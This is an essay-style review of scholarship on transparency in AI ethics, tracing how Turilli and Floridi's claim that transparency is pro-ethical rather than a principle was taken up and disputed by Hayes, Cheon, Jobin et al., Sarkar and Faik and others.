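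In the 2009 paper, the first set of words is only a list of factors that matter to users, but Turilli and Floridi define transparency by the provider's choice. The second citation is better supported, since they say that disclosed information is supposed to be comprehensible.

A bank that publishes the code of its loan program has practised transparency under the 2009 definition, because it chose to make the code accessible. An applicant who cannot read code, however, gains very little transparency under the 2016 definition. The later definition suits the applicant better, but it no longer describes something the bank did.

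### Explicability

In 2018, Floridi and a group of co-authors proposed "explicability" as a principle for AI, alongside four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) summarises explicability as a combination of intelligibility ("How does it work?") and accountability ("Who is responsible for the way it works?").

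Accountability fits the 2009 paper's claim that transparency is not itself an ethical principle, because accountability was already on Turilli and Floridi's list of ethical principles. Intelligibility is harder to place, because it looks like a kind of transparency and can be as ethically neutral as a notice about new e-mail. Cheon remarks that no one would argue for a duty to make AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, explicable. By the 2009 paper's reasoning, then, intelligibility is not an ethical principle either.

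Floridi could reply that accountability depends on intelligibility, because people cannot hold anyone responsible for a system they do not understand. That would make the two positions consistent, but explicability would then be less of a new principle than it sounds, since it would consist of accountability plus the information required for it. Cheon complains that Floridi and his colleagues never made clear whether explicability is a strict requirement or only a recommendation.

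### Seventy-three guidelines out of 84

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents on ethical AI from companies, governments and other bodies. They found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, ahead of justice and fairness (68) and privacy (47). But they also quoted Turilli and Floridi's claim that transparency is not a principle, and suggested that its "proethical nature" might partly explain why it appeared most often.

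That is plausible, because if transparency serves many principles, people who disagree about which one matters most can still all ask for it. Most guidelines presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and some also recommended it as a means to justice, freedom or trust. But the count also depends on how Jobin and colleagues sorted the terms. They put eight under transparency, including "communication" and "showing", and only two under privacy. The guidelines also agreed less than the count implies, since some called for developers to disclose source code, and others the limitations of a system or the money invested in it.

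Software researchers used the article too. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), which evaluates a method for bringing ethics into software development, cites Turilli and Floridi for the view that transparency is a "pro-ethical circumstance" that lets developers build principles into their work. If nobody can find out why a self-driving car crashed, nobody can assess the decisions that led to the crash. The paper calls for transparency about both a system and how people developed it, which is close to the 2009 proposal on how organisations produce information. But it cites the article only for the claim that transparency can help ethics, although the article gave equal weight to the claim that transparency can harm it.

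### Hayes's duty of transparency

Hayes, later lead author of the 2022 definition of transparency, criticised the 2009 claim directly in a 2020 paper on algorithms in policing and criminal justice. He agreed with much of it, granting that transparency is valuable for what it brings about and not for its own sake. But he held that transparency is still a value and an ethical principle, and he found the label "pro-ethical" somewhat curious.

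His argument relies on ethical intuitionism, a theory that owes much to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and can recognise them without deriving them from a single rule. Each is a prima facie duty, which means that it is real but that a weightier duty can override it. Robert Audi later connected these duties with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Hayes adds a duty of transparency one level down, much as a professional code applies general duties to a particular job. It is a duty to make things knowable, and he derives it from five of the basic duties:

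- **Beneficence:** sharing knowledge does people good.
- **Self-improvement:** people often need knowledge to improve themselves.
- **Veracity:** transparency requires true information.
- **Justice:** depriving people of knowledge would be unjust.
- **Fidelity:** those who take on certain kinds of power implicitly promise to be open.

These duties do not all support disclosure equally. The duty of veracity forbids lying but does not oblige an organisation to say anything. Self-improvement gives people a reason to seek knowledge, but no claim to what others know. Keeping someone in ignorance is unjust only if that person was entitled to know, which is the point in dispute. Beneficence and fidelity give stronger support. A police force that uses a program to decide whom to watch has power that carries an expectation of openness, and the people it watches could use the information. A furniture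 company has made no such promise of openness. The argument therefore supports a fairly strong duty to disclose for public authorities and a weaker one for most businesses.

Hayes does not want authorities to publish everything. The Chicago police had a list of people scored from 1 to 500 on their risk of involvement in gun violence, as victim or perpetrator. Publishing the names would invade these people's privacy and could make it hard for them to find work, so the duty not to harm them takes priority. Where duties seem evenly matched, Hayes suggests asking which choice avoids treating people merely as means. The police may refuse to tell a driver how to defeat their number-plate cameras, since the refusal probably does the driver no harm. A defendant whose risk score could lead to an unfair prison sentence has a much stronger claim to know what went into it.

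An overridden duty still has some force. If the police cannot show an algorithm to the public, Hayes thinks they should still let an expert agency inspect it and report its findings. He also thinks that if nobody can explain an algorithm's decisions, people should not use it where it risks serious harm.

### Liberty, brakes and traffic lights

Hayes answers the point that disclosure can do harm by comparing transparency with liberty. People use their liberty to do terrible things, but liberty is still a value, and its misuse shows only that values can conflict. Similarly, leaking irrelevant details about a private person is bad because it conflicts with privacy.

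Neither Turilli nor Floridi seems to have published a reply. They could have argued that the comparison with liberty covers harmful disclosures but not neutral ones, which were the starting point of their 2009 argument. Hayes could answer that even the e-mail notice does a little good, because he holds that knowledge is good in itself. But this view also implies that there is some moral reason to publish trivial information, such as the serial number of every printer in the building.

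Hayes also says that transparency is always good when people practise it in line with their final duty, meaning what they ought to do once all the reasons are considered, including the avoidance of harm. This is true, but it does not show that transparency is an ethical principle. Lending money is also always right when all the reasons together favour it, but it is not considered an ethical principle.

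On the main point, though, Hayes has the stronger argument. Both sides treat transparency as an instrument, and a person can have a duty concerning an instrument. Drivers, for example, ought to keep their brakes in order, although brakes have no value in themselves. Hayes regards accountability as instrumental too, and Turilli and Floridi count it as a principle. Turilli and Floridi can still say that transparency is not a principle "in itself", but this is compatible with a real duty to be transparent.

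In practice, the two views differ most over who has to give a reason. Suppose a city buys a program to time its traffic lights and a resident asks how it works. For Hayes, the city owes an answer unless it has a good reason to refuse. For Turilli and Floridi, the city should first ask whether any ethical principle depends on the answer. If none does, the choice to answer or not is neutral. Both views serve the defendant with the risk score equally well, since accountability depends on the information.

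Hayes is less fair to the article's second relation, regulation. He reads it as a conflict of duties, in which privacy is a reason to disclose less. This reading leaves out Turilli and Floridi's view that disclosure can also serve privacy, when an organisation publishes the limits it observes. For example, the Chicago police could have kept the names on their list secret while publishing who had access to them, how long the police kept them and how a person could get off the list. Hayes would probably welcome this, because he thinks the public should nearly always know that an algorithm exists and what part it plays.

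### Overload and gaming

Floridi returned to the claim in 2021, when he updated the 2016 map with Tsamados, Aggarwal and others in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They repeat the 2009 wording and warn against "confusing transparency for an end in itself". Their literature search ended in March 2020, and they do not defend the claim against an objection like Hayes's. Like Turilli and Floridi in 2009, they warn against disclosing too much, which can make an algorithm more opaque to its users. They add that information can help people game the system, which gives an advantage to groups with the technical skill to do so.

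Hayes counts a thing as transparent only if people can find and understand the relevant information, so by his definition an organisation that overloads its users with detail has not been transparent. His definition does not rule out gaming in the same way, because someone who learns how a fraud detector works and evades it has found, understood and used the relevant information. Gaming is therefore better evidence than overload that transparency itself can do harm, although Hayes would still say that another duty outweighs transparency.

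Tsamados and colleagues want people who call for transparency to specify what should be transparent and at which layer of a system. They do not conclude that developers should disclose less across the board. One proposal they discuss would give every dataset a datasheet, like those that accompany electronic components, listing its characteristics and recommended uses. This resembles the 2009 idea of disclosing how an organisation produced its information, but it applies earlier, to the data a program learns from before it produces anything.

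### Is transparency ever an end in itself?

Hayes, Turilli and Floridi all value transparency for its results. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) does not enter their dispute, but it describes an alternative, in which democratic self-government is an end in itself. On this view, citizens should be able to see how the state uses algorithms even if seeing it improves nothing. The argument that public transparency makes officials behave better does not apply where they would behave the same anyway.

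On the first view, if a benefits office's program made no mistakes and its staff always acted properly, publishing how the program works might achieve nothing. On the second, citizens who could not find out how the office decides would still not be fully governing themselves. Turilli and Floridi could treat self-government as one more principle that depends on information, but that seems a little weak, because knowing what the government does is arguably part of governing oneself, as voting is part of an election. The argument from self-government applies only to public bodies, however, so it gives a toy company no reason to publish anything.

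### Transparency without a discloser

In their 2022 paper, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen cite Turilli and Floridi for the common view that transparency is a matter of intentional disclosure, and they reject that view. They argue that openness is an attitude, while transparency is a state of affairs that anyone can bring about, including leakers and journalists. Edward Snowden made American surveillance more transparent, though the National Security Agency had not been open at all. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

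A defendant has good reason to prefer this definition, since the figures are equally useful whoever releases them. It is less helpful for judging organisations, because the National Security Agency deserves no credit for what Snowden revealed. Turilli and Floridi were asking what organisations themselves should disclose.

The two papers are closer on value. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen call transparency "moral" when people have enough information to say how something supports or conflicts with the relevant values. This is roughly the kind of disclosure that Turilli and Floridi thought was not neutral. For example, if a campaign group asks whether a credit-scoring program is fair, the lender should supply what the group needs to check this, such as results broken down by personal characteristics, but it need not publish all its code. Buijsman's 2024 value-based account also bases what people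 should disclose about an AI system on the values at stake.

Meanwhile, summaries were losing the distinction between a principle and a pro-ethical condition. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) introduces transparency as an "ethical principle". It then describes how disclosure can support or compromise ethical principles, in words very close to Turilli and Floridi's explanation of a pro-ethical condition.

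### Two recent papers

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the same questions without building on the article. Cheon argues that people who develop and use learning algorithms have a prima facie duty to make them explicable, and that explicability is instrumental. People assessed by an algorithm need it to trust the result with good reason, and people who use one to make decisions need it to judge when to overrule the algorithm. More accurate diagnosis, a need for speed or an applicant's privacy can override the duty.

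Cheon's view has the same structure as Hayes's, but it stands up better to the argument from neutral cases. Cheon's duty applies only in morally significant situations, mainly those in which an algorithm assesses people in ways that affect their lives, so it does not cover AlphaGo or the e-mail notice. Cheon describes these situations independently enough for a bank to know that its loan program is covered. This is a reply to the objection that any rule looks like a principle once the cases where it does not matter are removed.

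Cheon also considers the objection that reliability is enough, since people take pills without knowing how they work, as long as the pills are safe and effective and they know when to take them. Cheon replies that people expect a decision about them to be fair as well as accurate, and that nobody can tell whether an opaque decision was fair. The second claim goes too far, because ProPublica found a large disparity in COMPAS by comparing its predictions with what defendants later did. But a defendant still needs an explanation to learn why the program gave him a high score, which he cannot learn from a comparison of groups.

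Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, extend the demand for transparency from an AI system to the organisation behind it. They write about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the intended values. A developer might publish the instructions it gave to the people who rated its model's answers. Readers would then learn something about the model's values, but not whether the developer chose those values to please customers, satisfy a regulator or follow professional standards. Sarkar and Faik call the study of such causes "structural transparency".

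Sarkar and Faik are particularly interested in companies that talk about ethics while deciding everything on commercial grounds. They ask whether the ethical commitment lasts, whether it shapes core practices such as evaluation, and whether the company has a credible way of settling conflicts between ethics and profit. Turilli and Floridi similarly said in 2009 that organisations must show how they prioritise their principles and put them into practice, but they expected organisations to give this account themselves. Sarkar and Faik rely instead on an outside analyst, who works from interviews, policy documents and press releases. That is sensible because a company stands to gain from a flattering account, although the company will have written many of the documents the analyst uses.

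In their hypothetical example, a public university hires an outside company to provide an AI tutor, and the company keeps control of the safety principles and data that shape the tutor's answers. The university sees the company's safety reports and runs some basic tests of its own. If a student asked why the tutor behaves as it does, the university could disclose everything it knows and still be unable to answer the question.
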